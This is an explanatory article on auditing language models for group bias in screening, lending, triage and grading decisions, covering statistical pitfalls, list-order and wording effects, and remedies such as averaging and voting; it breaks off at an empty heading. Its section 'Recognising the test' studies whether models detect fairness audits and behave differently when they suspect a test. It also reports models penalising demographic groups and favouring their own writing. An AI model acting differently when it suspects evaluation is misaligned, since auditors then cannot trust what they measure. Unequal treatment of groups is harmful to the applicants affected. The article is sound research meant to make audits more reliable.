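Unequal error rates alone do not show an auditor that a model is unreliable or has the wrong target. If a model wrongly rejects a larger share of able people from group B than from group A, it may be less accurate about group B. It may also be equally accurate about equally able people, with a larger share of group B's able members near the cut-off. When ability has the same distribution in both groups, as in the original screening example, the second explanation is ruled out, and different error rates do point to a fault in the model.

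A more accurate screen eases the conflict, since error rates can't be unequal if there are no errors. But in the 2008 simulations, moderate improvements in reliability narrowed the gap in positive predictive value much more than the gap in sensitivity. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts suggest focusing on accuracy near the cut-off, for instance by choosing questions that best separate borderline candidates.

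Separate cut-offs for each group could even out some error rates, but equally able people would then have different chances of being accepted. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts quote the statistician Howard Wainer, who distinguishes measurements from contests. He thinks a measurement, such as a doctor's estimate of a patient's risk, should use everything that improves it, including group membership. In a contest for a job or a college place, he thinks it improper to prefer one of two people with equal scores because of their background. Borsboom and his colleagues tend to agree, but they warn that treating equal scores equally could encourage prejudice if more of the people accepted from a minority turn out to be unsuited.

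### Does a language model have anything to measure?

Invariance tests assume that the construct is stable enough to measure. *Position*, a paper by Sühr, Dorner and colleagues that first appeared in 2025, argues that tests designed for humans don't guarantee this when they are given to language models. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot is dead.

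Sühr and colleagues illustrate the problem with a personality questionnaire that asks people whether they are "inventive". In a human sample, the answer had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so that trait explained 0.60², or 36%, of the variation in answers. When they gave GPT-4 the questionnaire 100 times, the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained only about 6%. They concede that it is debatable whether 100 runs of one model resemble a population of people.

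Other studies have found similar faults. Questionnaires often ask about the same trait in opposite ways, such as whether someone is talkative or quiet, and people who agree with one statement tend to disagree with the other. *GYROval* (2026), a paper about testing models' cultural values, reports correlations between such opposites of −0.69 to −0.82 in people but +0.61 to +0.81 in language models. Most of the variation in the models' answers came from answering habits, such as agreeing with everything. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) had 37 models stand in for survey respondents. On average, the models' answers did not statistically distinguish 67% of the pairs of qualities that the surveys were meant to measure separately, compared with four of 12 pairs for people's answers.

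The most relevant evidence on group bias comes from *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025), which gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality that were designed for humans, and compared the scores with the models' behaviour. The test for sexism was writing reference letters for men and women, and the test for racism was recommending neighbourhoods to Black and white users who were otherwise identical.

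The questionnaire scores correlated with each other much as they do in people. For example, models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47). But models with lower sexism or racism scores tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism, yet its letters for women emphasised warmth and generosity, which can count against women in hiring. Without a check against behaviour, the agreement between the questionnaires would have looked like good evidence that they worked.

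Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, argue that when a model plays the part of a person, researchers should measure it with human questionnaires, exactly as they would measure that person. They also consider invariance tests too strict, because human populations often fail them, and prefer methods that show whether simulations are improving. *GYROval* notes that a well-known index of human values is not invariant between countries. This is a fair objection to rejecting a model over a small misfit, but it does not explain why statements that people treat as opposites go together in models, or why lower racism scores went with worse behaviour.

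Another response is to look for constructs that suit models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats a model's capabilities as hidden qualities and requires different measures of the same capability to share a common signal. But writing questions specifically for models may not be enough. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used a questionnaire designed for language models and still found that the models' descriptions of themselves did not match their behaviour.

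The objection applies much less to audits of models that grade texts or make decisions about people. Sühr and colleagues observe that fairness research usually treats the model as the measuring instrument and people as its subjects. A screening model can give equally able applicants from different groups different scores without having any attitude towards those groups. To estimate how the model scores applicants, an auditor needs a construct that is stable in the applicants, and consistent enough behaviour from one version of the model with one prompt.

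### What a consistent penalty leaves open

Suppose an audit avoids all these problems. It matches applicants on an accurate work trial and finds that the model's acceptance rate is 20 percentage points lower for group B among both able and unable applicants. Scatter alone cannot explain this, because extra random errors about group B would have raised that group's acceptance rate among unable applicants.

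The penalty may still come from prejudiced labels, from a wrong rule learned from sound labels, or from certificates that the model cannot interpret. More invariance tests will measure the penalty more precisely, but they will not show which of these causes it.

The labels can narrow down the possible causes. If the recruiters' past decisions also show a 20-point gap between equally able applicants, the model has probably copied it. If the labels show no gap, they are not the source, and a little further tuning can help show whether the model learned the wrong rule or lacks an ability. If the labels show a 12-point gap, they may account for part of the penalty, and training or poor information may account for the other eight points. Kwako and colleagues' study of English tests allowed this kind of comparison because it included the human scores used to train the model.

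A gap in the labels is a specification failure only if the company did not intend it. Evidence of what the company intended lies outside the data, in job descriptions, instructions to recruiters and any affirmative action policy it adopted before the audit.

A company that uses a commercial language model usually controls only the prompt. It can correct a vague instruction and see whether the penalty disappears. The penalty may remain, as the gap for women did when Wang and Song added a definition of hate speech. An auditor would then need the developer's labels and reward data to tell a specification failure from a learning failure.

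## Could the audit itself create or hide the bias?

An audit can be unreliable too. If one audit finds that a model favours a group and another finds that the same model penalises that group, the model may be inconsistent, or the auditors may have asked different questions.

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) had fourteen models judge invented appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education, under names that suggested the claimant's race. When the models rated one appeal at a time from 1 to 5, Asian claimants scored 0.05 points higher than White ones, and Black claimants 0.09 points higher. When the models ranked several appeals side by side, Asian claimants came 0.067 places lower than White ones, and Black claimants did about as well as White ones. These effects are tiny, but an audit would report a bias for or against Asian claimants depending on whether it used only ratings or only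 rankings.

### Looking for the reversal elsewhere

In September 2026, Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They used 12 invented cases from each field and presented each case under 40 names that suggested men and women from four racial groups. They tested Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, Qwen3.5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model rated cases from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions such as whether to shortlist an applicant, and ranked four cases at a time, with ties allowed. The study took 40,726 requests, including checks and follow-ups.

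The researchers planned 36 comparisons, covering Black, Hispanic and Asian people versus White people, and women versus men, in every field and format. About two of 36 would look significant by chance alone, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests, and none remained significant. In their main test, they detected no difference between ratings and rankings in the gap for Black job applicants.

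A small preference in the ratings may still be real. Black job applicants scored 0.047 points higher than White ones, about half of Lukk's figure. Before the correction, the 95% confidence interval (0.002 to 0.092) just excludes zero. Lending shows a similar advantage. In the yes-or-no decisions, however, Black applicants' shortlisting rate was 0.2 percentage points lower, with a confidence interval from 0.5 points lower to 0.2 points higher. These models therefore did not favour Black names as much as many of those in the earlier 14-model hiring audit did.

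### What a null result can rule out

An audit with too few cases would find nothing even if a gap existed, so a null result is informative only if the audit could have found one. The detection floor is the smallest true gap that an audit would find significant 80% of the time. It is about 2.8 times the standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary if the auditor repeated the study. The floor also influences which biases researchers report. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) detected effects of 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points, and the smallest came from experiments with larger samples or less strict corrections.

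An auditor can also plant a disparity of known size and check that the analysis recovers it. When Vohra and Ravikiran did this in the triage rankings, the analysis estimated planted disparities of 0.50 and 0.25 at 0.48 and 0.19, both clearly above zero. It estimated one of 0.10 at 0.08, but with an interval that included zero, so this check is weakest at the small sizes in dispute. Planting a disparity in the rankings also tests only the statistics, not whether the models noticed what the names implied. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) used a tougher check, in which the disparity was part of the hate-speech classifier under audit.

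An equivalence test requires evidence that any gap is too small to matter. The auditor chooses a margin in advance and concludes that the gap is smaller than the margin only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside it. Vohra and Ravikiran used Lukk's published effects as margins: 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 places for rankings. The ratings passed in all three fields, though in hiring the interval reached 0.084.

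For rankings, the first hiring sample was too small. After seeing that result, the researchers collected 12,000 more ranked positions and disclosed that they had added them later. The combined estimate was 0.008 places, with an interval from about −0.04 to +0.05, which is within the margin. The researchers did not collect more data for the other two fields.

| Rankings in | Standard error | Detection floor | Half-width of the 90% interval | Narrow enough to exclude 0.067? |
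|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, both samples | 0.027 | 0.074 | 0.044 | Yes |
| Lending | 0.047 | 0.132 | 0.077 | No |
| Triage | 0.083 | 0.232 | 0.137 | No |

In the lending sample, even an estimate of zero would have had an interval from −0.077 to +0.077, so the sample could not have ruled out a penalty of 0.067 places. The triage sample was even less able to rule it out.

The exclusion in hiring also applies only to the comparison of Black with White applicants, whereas the published penalty of 0.067 places was for Asian claimants, and it holds only for rankings that permit ties. When the researchers gave Lukk's original appeals to their five models, both effects were in the published direction, but neither was distinguishable from zero. Something about the appeals may therefore produce the reversal, though the study does not show what.

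### The order of the candidates

In the same rankings, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest effect of race or sex was 0.049 standard deviations. The difference between the two could be chance, so list order mattered about as much as any demographic signal, and possibly more.

Vohra and Ravikiran rotated the order so that each race appeared equally often in each position. An auditor who always listed the White candidate first could have mistaken a model's preference for the first candidate for a racial preference. In real use, if an employer lists applicants alphabetically and one group's surnames tend to come later, a preference for the top of the list becomes bias against that group.

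No fixed adjustment would solve the problem, because the direction varies. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) had four models compare pairs of résumés in which one candidate was better qualified. All four chose the stronger candidate more often when that résumé came second. Two of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, chose it less than half the time when it came first. In a separate test, the researchers found no significant overall difference in scores between surnames associated with India's protected castes and tribes and other Indian surnames.

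*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that order has a pronounced effect on models with fewer than 32 billion parameters and almost no effect on models that reason before answering. Vohra and Ravikiran switched reasoning off wherever they could, so order may matter less in systems that leave reasoning on.

Rotating the order of candidates stops position from creating a group gap, but a strong position effect can still hide a preference. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) gives an example that also applies to names. Suppose a model picks whoever comes first in 80% of comparisons and picks the White-named candidate in 90% of the rest. With a rotated order, it picks the White-named candidate in 40% + 18% = 58% of comparisons. Applicants would face that 58% rate if the employer shuffled the list, but they might face a rate closer to 90% if a later version of the model stopped favouring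 the first position.

### Recognising the test

Vohra and Ravikiran also ran transparent rankings, in which the four candidates were copies of one case under names from four racial groups. The models tied the copies every time. In a new session, the researchers showed each model the request it had been given and asked it to say in its own words what the request was for. The models described 89% of these requests as tests of fairness or bias, compared with only 2% of the disguised rankings, in which the cases differed in quality as well as in name.

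The study cannot show whether models hide their preferences when they recognise a test. The researchers also gave the models four copies that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, with no racial contrast. The models tied all of those too, and called them fairness tests just as often. This weakens the case that they were hiding preferences, since they may have tied the copies because identical cases deserve identical ranks and the instructions allowed ties. But every set of identical cases was also easy to recognise as a test, so recognition could still have played a part. Transparent rankings gave no information about preference, so all the ranking estimates above come from disguised ones.

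The recognition rate depends on how researchers ask. When the question offered "a test of fairness or demographic bias" as one of five options, the models chose it for 70% of the disguised rankings. They also chose it for 74% of rankings that were disguised in the same way but contained no demographic contrast, so most of the apparent recognition came from the list of options.

Lukk found a similar contrast when models divided $10,000 among claimants. If the appeals differed only in names that suggested race, the typical model split the money equally every time. When the test was disguised, equal splits almost disappeared, and the average gap between White claimants and other groups rose from $36 to $121. Lukk suggests that the models may have split the money equally because they detected an audit and behaved well, because the prompts resembled bias tests from their training, or because equal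 shares were correct. Some of the rise may also be noise, since Lukk averaged the models' absolute gaps, which kept chance differences in opposite directions from canceling out.

Other evidence shows that a model can behave differently when it believes a prompt is a test. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values affect their answers, added a note to each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation, which greatly reduced the bias. The study treats this as evidence that hidden awareness of testing had not caused the original bias. If it had, the note should have made no difference. Even if a model can identify a test when asked about it afterwards, that awareness may not have affected its original answer.

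### Rewording the question

In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) made small edits to prompts about people with physical features such as long hair. One edit replaced "word" with "gendered pronoun" in a sentence the model had to finish, and another turned the sentence into a question. In most of the six models, such edits moved about half the probability from one pronoun to another, generally away from "he" and towards "they". When the researchers made gender more prominent in two published benchmarks, bias scores shifted and sometimes reversed. They see no need to assume that the models detected a test, because models may have learned from training data that such prompts usually go with neutral answers.

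The measured size of the shift also depends on what researchers record. Suppose an edit lowers the probability of "he" from 51% to 49% and raises "she" from 49% to 51%. An auditor who records only the likelier pronoun would see a complete reversal. Gao and Kreiss found larger shifts when they counted the models' chosen pronouns than when they compared probabilities.

However, asking for a gendered pronoun differs from asking for a word, so a model could reasonably answer the two differently. *Social Bias in Chinese Large Language Models under Social Media Expressions* (2026) illustrates the problem with three versions of a prompt about stereotypes, which asked what share of people hold a view, how common it is in public discussion, and how far people endorse it. The scores correlated at only 0.18 to 0.47 across 15 test items, but the three questions measure different things, and a well-informed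 person would also answer them differently.

In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) asked eight models whether they agreed with 200 stereotypes. They worded the question in five ways that kept the meaning constant, such as "Do you agree with this statement?" and "Is this a statement you agree with?" For 274 of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement (17.1%), the answer changed at least once.

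Some of those changes would have happened without any rewording. To find out how many, the researchers sent the same prompt three times for 320 of the combinations and compared the results with every possible set of three wordings. They matched the number of attempts because a model has more chances to change its answer in five attempts than in three. Answers changed in 10.5% of cases with rewording and 6.3% without. Repetition alone would therefore have produced most of the instability in this comparison.

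The extra 4.25 points are uncertain. The 95% interval is 1.0 to 7.5 points if each combination counts as independent evidence, but −0.5 to 9.0 if the analysis allows for similarities among answers from the same model. Individual models ranged from 8 points fewer changes with rewording to 15 points more.

In Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring study, a fault in the audit made two paraphrases seem to create a large racial gap. Under each new wording, Black applicants' ratings averaged about 0.4 points lower than White applicants'. But in this part of the study, the researchers had mistakenly assigned Black names more often to weaker applications, which had already scored 0.43 points lower under the original wording. When they compared ratings of the same applications, they found no detectable effect of wording.

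### A fault of the measure or a fact about the model?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of models' apparent sensitivity to prompt wording comes from rigid scoring. A program that accepts only "B" may mark a correct answer wrong if the model writes out the option instead. They tested seven models with 12 versions of each prompt. On one science test, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across the prompts was 0.28 under rigid scoring, but 0.005 when another language model judged the answers.

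That explanation probably accounts for little of the instability in *BiAxisBias*, where models had to write yes or no in a labelled field. But models are not always sensitive to wording. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) measured how models trade off immediate and later rewards, and found that varying the wording across 36 versions of the prompt made little difference.

If two questions mean the same thing and the auditor has read the answers correctly, a systematic change in the answers comes from the model rather than the audit. This is a reliability failure, and it will affect people whenever users phrase the same request differently.

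Whether that failure also counts as measurement error depends on what the auditor wants to know. If a company sends every application with the same prompt, the wording is part of the system it uses. Any penalty that prompt produces against group B is real for the applicants, even if a paraphrase would remove it. But a claim about the model in general needs more than one prompt. Gan and colleagues compared small audits with the average score over 360 prompts. An audit that took 200 responses from a single prompt missed that average by 10.6 percentage points, while one that spread 200 responses at random over the prompts and statements missed it by 1.9. The average gives equal weight to kinds of prompt that a particular company might never use, so it is still not a model's "true" bias.

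Broader sampling helps less when tests measure different things. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran ten tests of occupational gender bias on ten leading models. Eight of the tests detected bias, but they agreed on how to rank the models no more than chance would produce. To check whether the models were too similar to rank, the researchers added six weaker ones. Several tests then gave more repeatable rankings, but the tests still did not agree with each other. The direction of the bias also differed between tests. Models mostly favoured women when they had to choose between equal candidates, but their free writing followed male stereotypes. With so few models, the study could have missed weak agreement, but it gives a buyer little reason to choose the model with the best score on a single test.

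### What a sound audit varies and reports

An employer should start the audit with the prompt, question format and settings it will use in hiring, because a model that passes when it rates applications may fail when it ranks them. The auditor should use several names per group, rotate the order of the applications, include paraphrases that keep the meaning, and repeat some tests unchanged to measure noise. Every group's names must appear on the same applications. Ranking tests should include identical applications and also equivalent ones worded differently to disguise the match. The auditor should also add a known disparity, about as small as the gap that matters, and check that the analysis detects it.

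An audit should report how often the model tied candidates, refused or declined to choose. In Guey and colleagues' study, two well-known tests found almost no bias because most models nearly always answered "unknown" or "equal". *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* likewise found that so many answers were of this kind that too few others remained to make its group measures informative. Fish and colleagues publish a reliability score beside each measured tendency so readers can see whether a model's choices were coherent enough for the tendency to be meaningful.

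To claim that there is no bias, an auditor also needs to know the smallest bias the audit could detect and to fix in advance the largest bias that would count as negligible. *Relative Bias* (2025) bases this margin on how much a set of comparison models differ from each other, so a model could pass because the others share its bias. Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins from an earlier study's results, which don't measure harm either. An employer could instead decide before the audit how many lost interviews would be too many. Vohra and Ravikiran's interval for shortlisting is compatible with a gap of up to 0.5 percentage points against Black applicants, which would mean 250 lost interviews among 50,000 Black applicants.

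## Which remedies reduce inconsistency, and what do they leave in place?

When an audit shows that a model's answers vary, the simplest remedy is to ask the model several times and combine the answers. A company can also add other models, pass cases with inconsistent answers to a person, or train on more examples from the group the model serves badly. All of these can reduce the variation, but they usually leave a consistent penalty against one group in place, and some increase its effect.

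### Averaging

A score is made up of what the applicant deserves, any constant offset for the applicant's group, and random scatter. If a single score has a standard deviation of *σ*, the average of *n* independent scores has a standard deviation of *σ*/√*n*. Averaging the scores from four calls therefore halves the scatter, and averaging 100 reduces it to a tenth. Averaging doesn't reduce the offset, because it is the same in every score.

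Suppose a company interviews everyone who scores at least 70, and the model takes 5 points off everyone in group B. Two applicants, one from each group, both deserve 72.

| Scores averaged | Standard deviation | Group A applicant gets an interview | Group B applicant gets an interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 58% | 38% |
| 16 | 2.5 | 79% | 12% |
| 100 | 1 | 98% | 0.1% |

Luck often hides the penalty when an applicant is scored once, but averaging 100 scores removes most of the luck, so the penalty decides the outcome. Averaging still helps a group B applicant who deserves a score of 80, raising the chance of an interview from 69% with one score to 98% with 16. Its effect on the gap between the groups depends on how many people in group B deserve scores between 70 and 75.

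### Stable scores that are wrong

In an audit dated August 2026, Sunkavalli had 12 models from four companies score 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Each model scored each essay three times. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below, a gap of 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. An examiner who chose a model by its correlation with human scores would have missed this gap, because all 12 correlations were between 0.47 and 0.56.

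Nine of the twelve models met the audit's standard of repeatability with a single scoring, and the other three needed two. Differences between repeated scores from the same model made up only 7.8% of the variation in scores, so averaging a model's repeated scores cannot remove more than that. It leaves in place the differences in severity between models, which made up 16.7% of the variation, and consistent disagreements between models about particular essays, which made up another 14.3%.

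Repetition did not make the scores accurate. Sunkavalli also used four sets of English essays that two trained people had scored. In three of the four sets, even the best model's typical error was larger than the typical difference between the two people's scores.

Correcting a model's severity requires human scores. An examiner has people score some anchor essays, then shifts all the model's scores by the difference between its average and theirs. Amazon's Nova Lite, the harshest of the cheaper models, scored essays 148 points too low on average. With a pass mark of 600, it failed 56% of all essays when their human scores were passes. Calibration on 100 anchor essays cut that share to 10% but raised the share it wrongly passed from 1% to 16%, so it still misclassified about a quarter of all essays.

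Correcting scores with ten anchor essays reduced the typical error across the models from 191 points to 167, and using 100 anchors reduced it only a little further, to 160. The correction stops being valid when the model changes. Average scores for the same essays fell by 133 points between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, which a school could have mistaken for a sharp decline in its pupils' writing.

These differences are between graders. The audit could not test for bias between groups of writers because the essays came without demographic information. Adding the same number of points to every score would not remove such bias either. Suppose a model scores group A 20 points too low and group B 50 points too low, and each group wrote half of the anchor essays. The examiner adds the average error, 35 points, to every score. Group A's scores are now 15 points too high and group B's are 15 points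 too low, so the 30-point gap remains. To find the gap, the examiner would have to compare the model's scores with the human scores separately for each group, and the human scores would have to be fair.

Some offsets depend on a group. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) placed nine models on a hatefulness scale that earlier researchers had built from the ratings of 11,143 people. The models differed from people both in overall severity and in how their ratings depended on the group a comment targeted.

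### Majority voting

For yes-or-no decisions, a company can take the majority of an odd number of answers. If a model rejects an applicant with probability *p* on each call, the chance that at least six of 11 independent calls reject is

*P* = Σ C(11, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(11 − *k*), summed over *k* = 6 to 11

where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* calls out of 11. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) gives the general version, known as the Condorcet jury theorem. If each vote is right more than half the time and the votes are independent, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of votes grows.

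Conversely, *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that if a model gives a particular wrong answer more often than the right one, the chance that a majority vote returns the right one falls to zero as the number of votes grows. Voting therefore pushes each decision towards the model's most common answer, which can widen or narrow a gap between groups. The table assumes all the applicants are able and everyone in a group has the same chance of rejection on each call.

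| One call: rejected in group B | One call: rejected in group A | Eleven votes: rejected in group B | Eleven votes: rejected in group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 75% | 25% |
| 30% | 10% | 8% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 70% | almost 100% | 92% |

The gap starts at 20 points in every row. Voting widens it to about 50 in the first row, because the usual answer is right for group A and wrong for group B. In the second row, the usual answer is right for both groups, so voting removes most of the errors and the gap narrows. The gap also narrows in the last row, but only because the company now rejects nearly everyone, so a smaller gap doesn't prove that voting has helped.

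If a 60% rejection rate instead means that the model rejects the same 60 people out of 100 on every call, voting changes nothing.

In the first version of the original screening example, each answer about group B had a one-in-three chance of being wrong. A majority vote over eleven answers would cut that to 12%. The company would then turn away about 29 able people from group B instead of 80, and advance about 218 people from the group instead of 180. It would advance 240 from group A. Voting helps here because the model has the right target and its usual answer is correct.

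### Panels of different models

Other models can outvote a model that makes the same mistake every time only if they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer.

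The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

where *k* is the number of models and *φ* the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 votes. Even an unlimited number of such models would be worth only about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time.

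*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that a panel of ten models was worth about 3.5 independent votes, and that neither model family nor prompt style explained the errors they shared. The study did not compare social groups. But if models learned similar prejudices from similar data, a panel would repeat those prejudices, and its agreement would make them look well supported.

Having several models vote can reduce a bias that they don't all share. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) studied models' tendency to prefer résumés they wrote over résumés written by people. GPT-4o's preference fell from 82% to 30% when it voted with models that had a weaker tendency. Each model favours its own writing, so the others are less likely to support its choice. But every model may share a prejudice against one group of applicants, and voting would then leave it in place.

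### What voting did to group bias

Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, tested how majority voting across repeated runs affects group errors. They gave two models profiles of real survey respondents, including race, gender, age, education and ideology, and asked how each person had voted in the US presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020. They took each prediction from either a single run or the majority of five, then compared each group's predicted vote share with the share its members had reported.

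Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answer all five times for more than 99% of people, so taking the majority answer could correct almost nothing. It predicted about 85% of individual votes correctly in 2020, but it put the Democratic share among men 8.5 to 10.6 points too low in all three elections. Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer for 10% to 16% of people. For both models, though, the largest error for any racial group was statistically indistinguishable between one run and the majority of five. Averaging the five answers instead of taking the majority changed group errors by at most 1.5 points.

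Voting reduced group differences when they came from wording. In *Prompt Fairness* (Zhong, Teku and Tandon, 2025), a small model predicted people's incomes from prompts that another model had reworded to imitate Black and White men and women. A majority vote over several paraphrases of each prompt cut the largest divergence between answers for different styles from 0.16 to about 0.09, where 0 means no difference. More similar answers are not necessarily more accurate, though, and the imitated styles may exaggerate real differences in how people write. In Priest's trial with consumer complaints, a vote over three standardised versions made little difference to disagreement about money.

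Combining separately trained models can benefit one group more than another. In *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained image models to classify faces by age, gender or race and averaged the outputs of ten models at a time. Averaging raised accuracy on every task. On the task of judging whether people were 40 or older, accuracy rose by 2.2 percentage points, but the gap between the shares of men and women judged to be 40 or older also widened by 2.2 points. Some other gaps narrowed slightly.

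The likely cause is that the models disagreed more about some groups than others. If ten models make different mistakes about group A and the same mistakes about group B, combining them corrects only the mistakes about group A. But when a gap arises by chance from one model's training sample, as many did in Cooper and colleagues' experiments, combining retrained models should reduce it.

Letting models discuss a case has less predictable effects than counting their votes. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) had groups of three models debate people's incomes and credit risk until they agreed, then compared each group's gap in accuracy between men and women with its members' gaps. Debate typically shrank the gap by 3% of its original size for income and 8% for credit. But one group had a gap of more than 13 points, although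 its members' individual gaps were 10.8 to 11.5 points.

Across all measures, the largest increases were up to tenfold. Some of this may be chance, since the income test covered 488 people and fewer than a dozen changed decisions could move a gap by two points. Tiny starting gaps may also explain some of it, because even a small rise can then be a large proportional increase.

Another approach gives some votes more weight. Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, trained a small model to score written reasoning for fairness. Each answer's vote has a weight proportional to *e*^(*r*/*τ*), where *r* is the score of the reasoning behind it and *τ* controls how much the scores matter. Suppose two lines of reasoning rely on a stereotype and score 0.2, while a third scores 0.8. If *τ* is 0.2, the third gets about 91% of the weight and outvotes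 the other two. If *τ* is very large, all three count almost equally.

On questions designed to elicit stereotypes, this method was over 25 percentage points more accurate than taking the majority of 32 answers. In predictions of reoffending, it cut the gap in false alarms between African American and white defendants by 25% to 75% without losing accuracy. The improvement comes from adding a second target, the scoring model's measure of fairness. That measure has errors too. Its training labels came from GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human labels 75% of the time, compared with 88% agreement between people.

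### Longer reasoning

A company can also use its extra computing to produce one longer answer. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* repeated Bai and colleagues' word-association test 50 times for each of 15 stereotypes, with and without reasoning. Higher scores mean stronger stereotypes, with a maximum of 1.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
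|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1 without, o3 with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The OpenAI row compares two different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. The Claude comparison is cleaner because the researchers changed only a setting. Reasoning did not similarly reduce associations unrelated to social groups, such as the negative feel of the word "cause". Claude may have learned to avoid prejudice but applied the rule only when reasoning let it notice that the task involved a stereotype. If so, reasoning partly repairs a learning failure.

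Luo, Maab and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable result in *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation*. They asked models questions about two people from different groups. When the text did not contain the answer, so that "unknown" was correct, three models trained to reason were more biased than comparable models without that training. The reasoning models' bias scores, calculated as the percentage of stereotyped answers minus the percentage of anti-stereotyped answers, were 6.6, 7.9 and 5.2, compared with 3.4, 7.1 and 1.0 for the others. When the text did contain the answer, two of the three reasoning models were less biased than their counterparts.

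The paired models also differed in their other training. When Luo and colleagues switched reasoning off in two of the reasoning models, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points and bias rose. In both studies, then, reasoning reduced bias or left it about the same within a single model, although a model trained to reason may be more biased than one that was not. Switching reasoning off may also impair a model that depends on it.

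The content of the reasoning mattered more than its length. Longer reasoning was only weakly associated with wrong answers, with correlations between length and correctness of −0.16 and −0.23 on the two kinds of question. In a sample of 300 faulty lines of reasoning, 85% relied on a stereotype and 74% added information that was not in the text. More reasoning gives a model more chances both to correct a first impression and to invent support for it.

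Reasoning does not reliably remove other biases in judgement either. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found no evidence that reasoning models were less prone to cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number. Reasoning may also make answers less consistent, since Hägele and colleagues found that variance accounted for a larger share of error when answers were longer. An employer that switches reasoning on should therefore remeasure both the gap between groups and the consistency of the model's decisions.

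### Passing unstable cases to a person

A system can abstain when it is unsure and leave the case to a person, but models do not reliably do this unprompted. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), most models picked one of two equally qualified candidates in more than 10% of cases where they should have abstained. A company can instead ask the model about each applicant five times and refer everyone who gets mixed answers to a person.

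In an earlier example, 20 of every 100 applicants in group A and 52 of every 100 in group B were borderline, each with a one-in-four chance of rejection. If that chance applies to each call, five calls give mixed answers for 76% of borderline applicants. The company would refer about 15 people from group A and 40 from group B to a recruiter. If referred applicants face a long wait, or the recruiter holds group B to a higher standard, the remedy burdens group B most. Eight people in group B whom the model rejects every time would never reach a recruiter.

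*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that uncertainty tends to be concentrated in under-represented groups, where abstention can widen existing disparities. It can even make the remaining decisions less accurate for a group. Suppose a model is right about 90 of 100 people in group A and 60 of 100 in group B:

| | Right and sure | Right but unsure | Wrong but sure | Wrong and unsure | Accuracy before | Accuracy after abstaining |
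|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 90% | 98% |
| Group B | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 60% | 50% |

Abstention removes 8 of the 10 errors in group A but only 10 of the 40 in group B, because the model is often confidently wrong about group B. It also removes half of group B's correct answers. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found the same widening gaps in five image and text datasets, and in some groups accuracy fell as the models abstained more. When the researchers first trained models to be about equally accurate for every group, abstention improved the results for all of them.

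Referral also assumes that people do better on the cases that confuse models. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*. They compared 17 models with eight people who rated summaries of news articles, and found that the cases models found hard correlated only weakly (0.145) with those people found hard. Many cases that are hard for models may therefore be easy for a person. But a company that refers only the cases on which models disagree will miss those where the models agree but are wrong.

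### More data for the poorly served group

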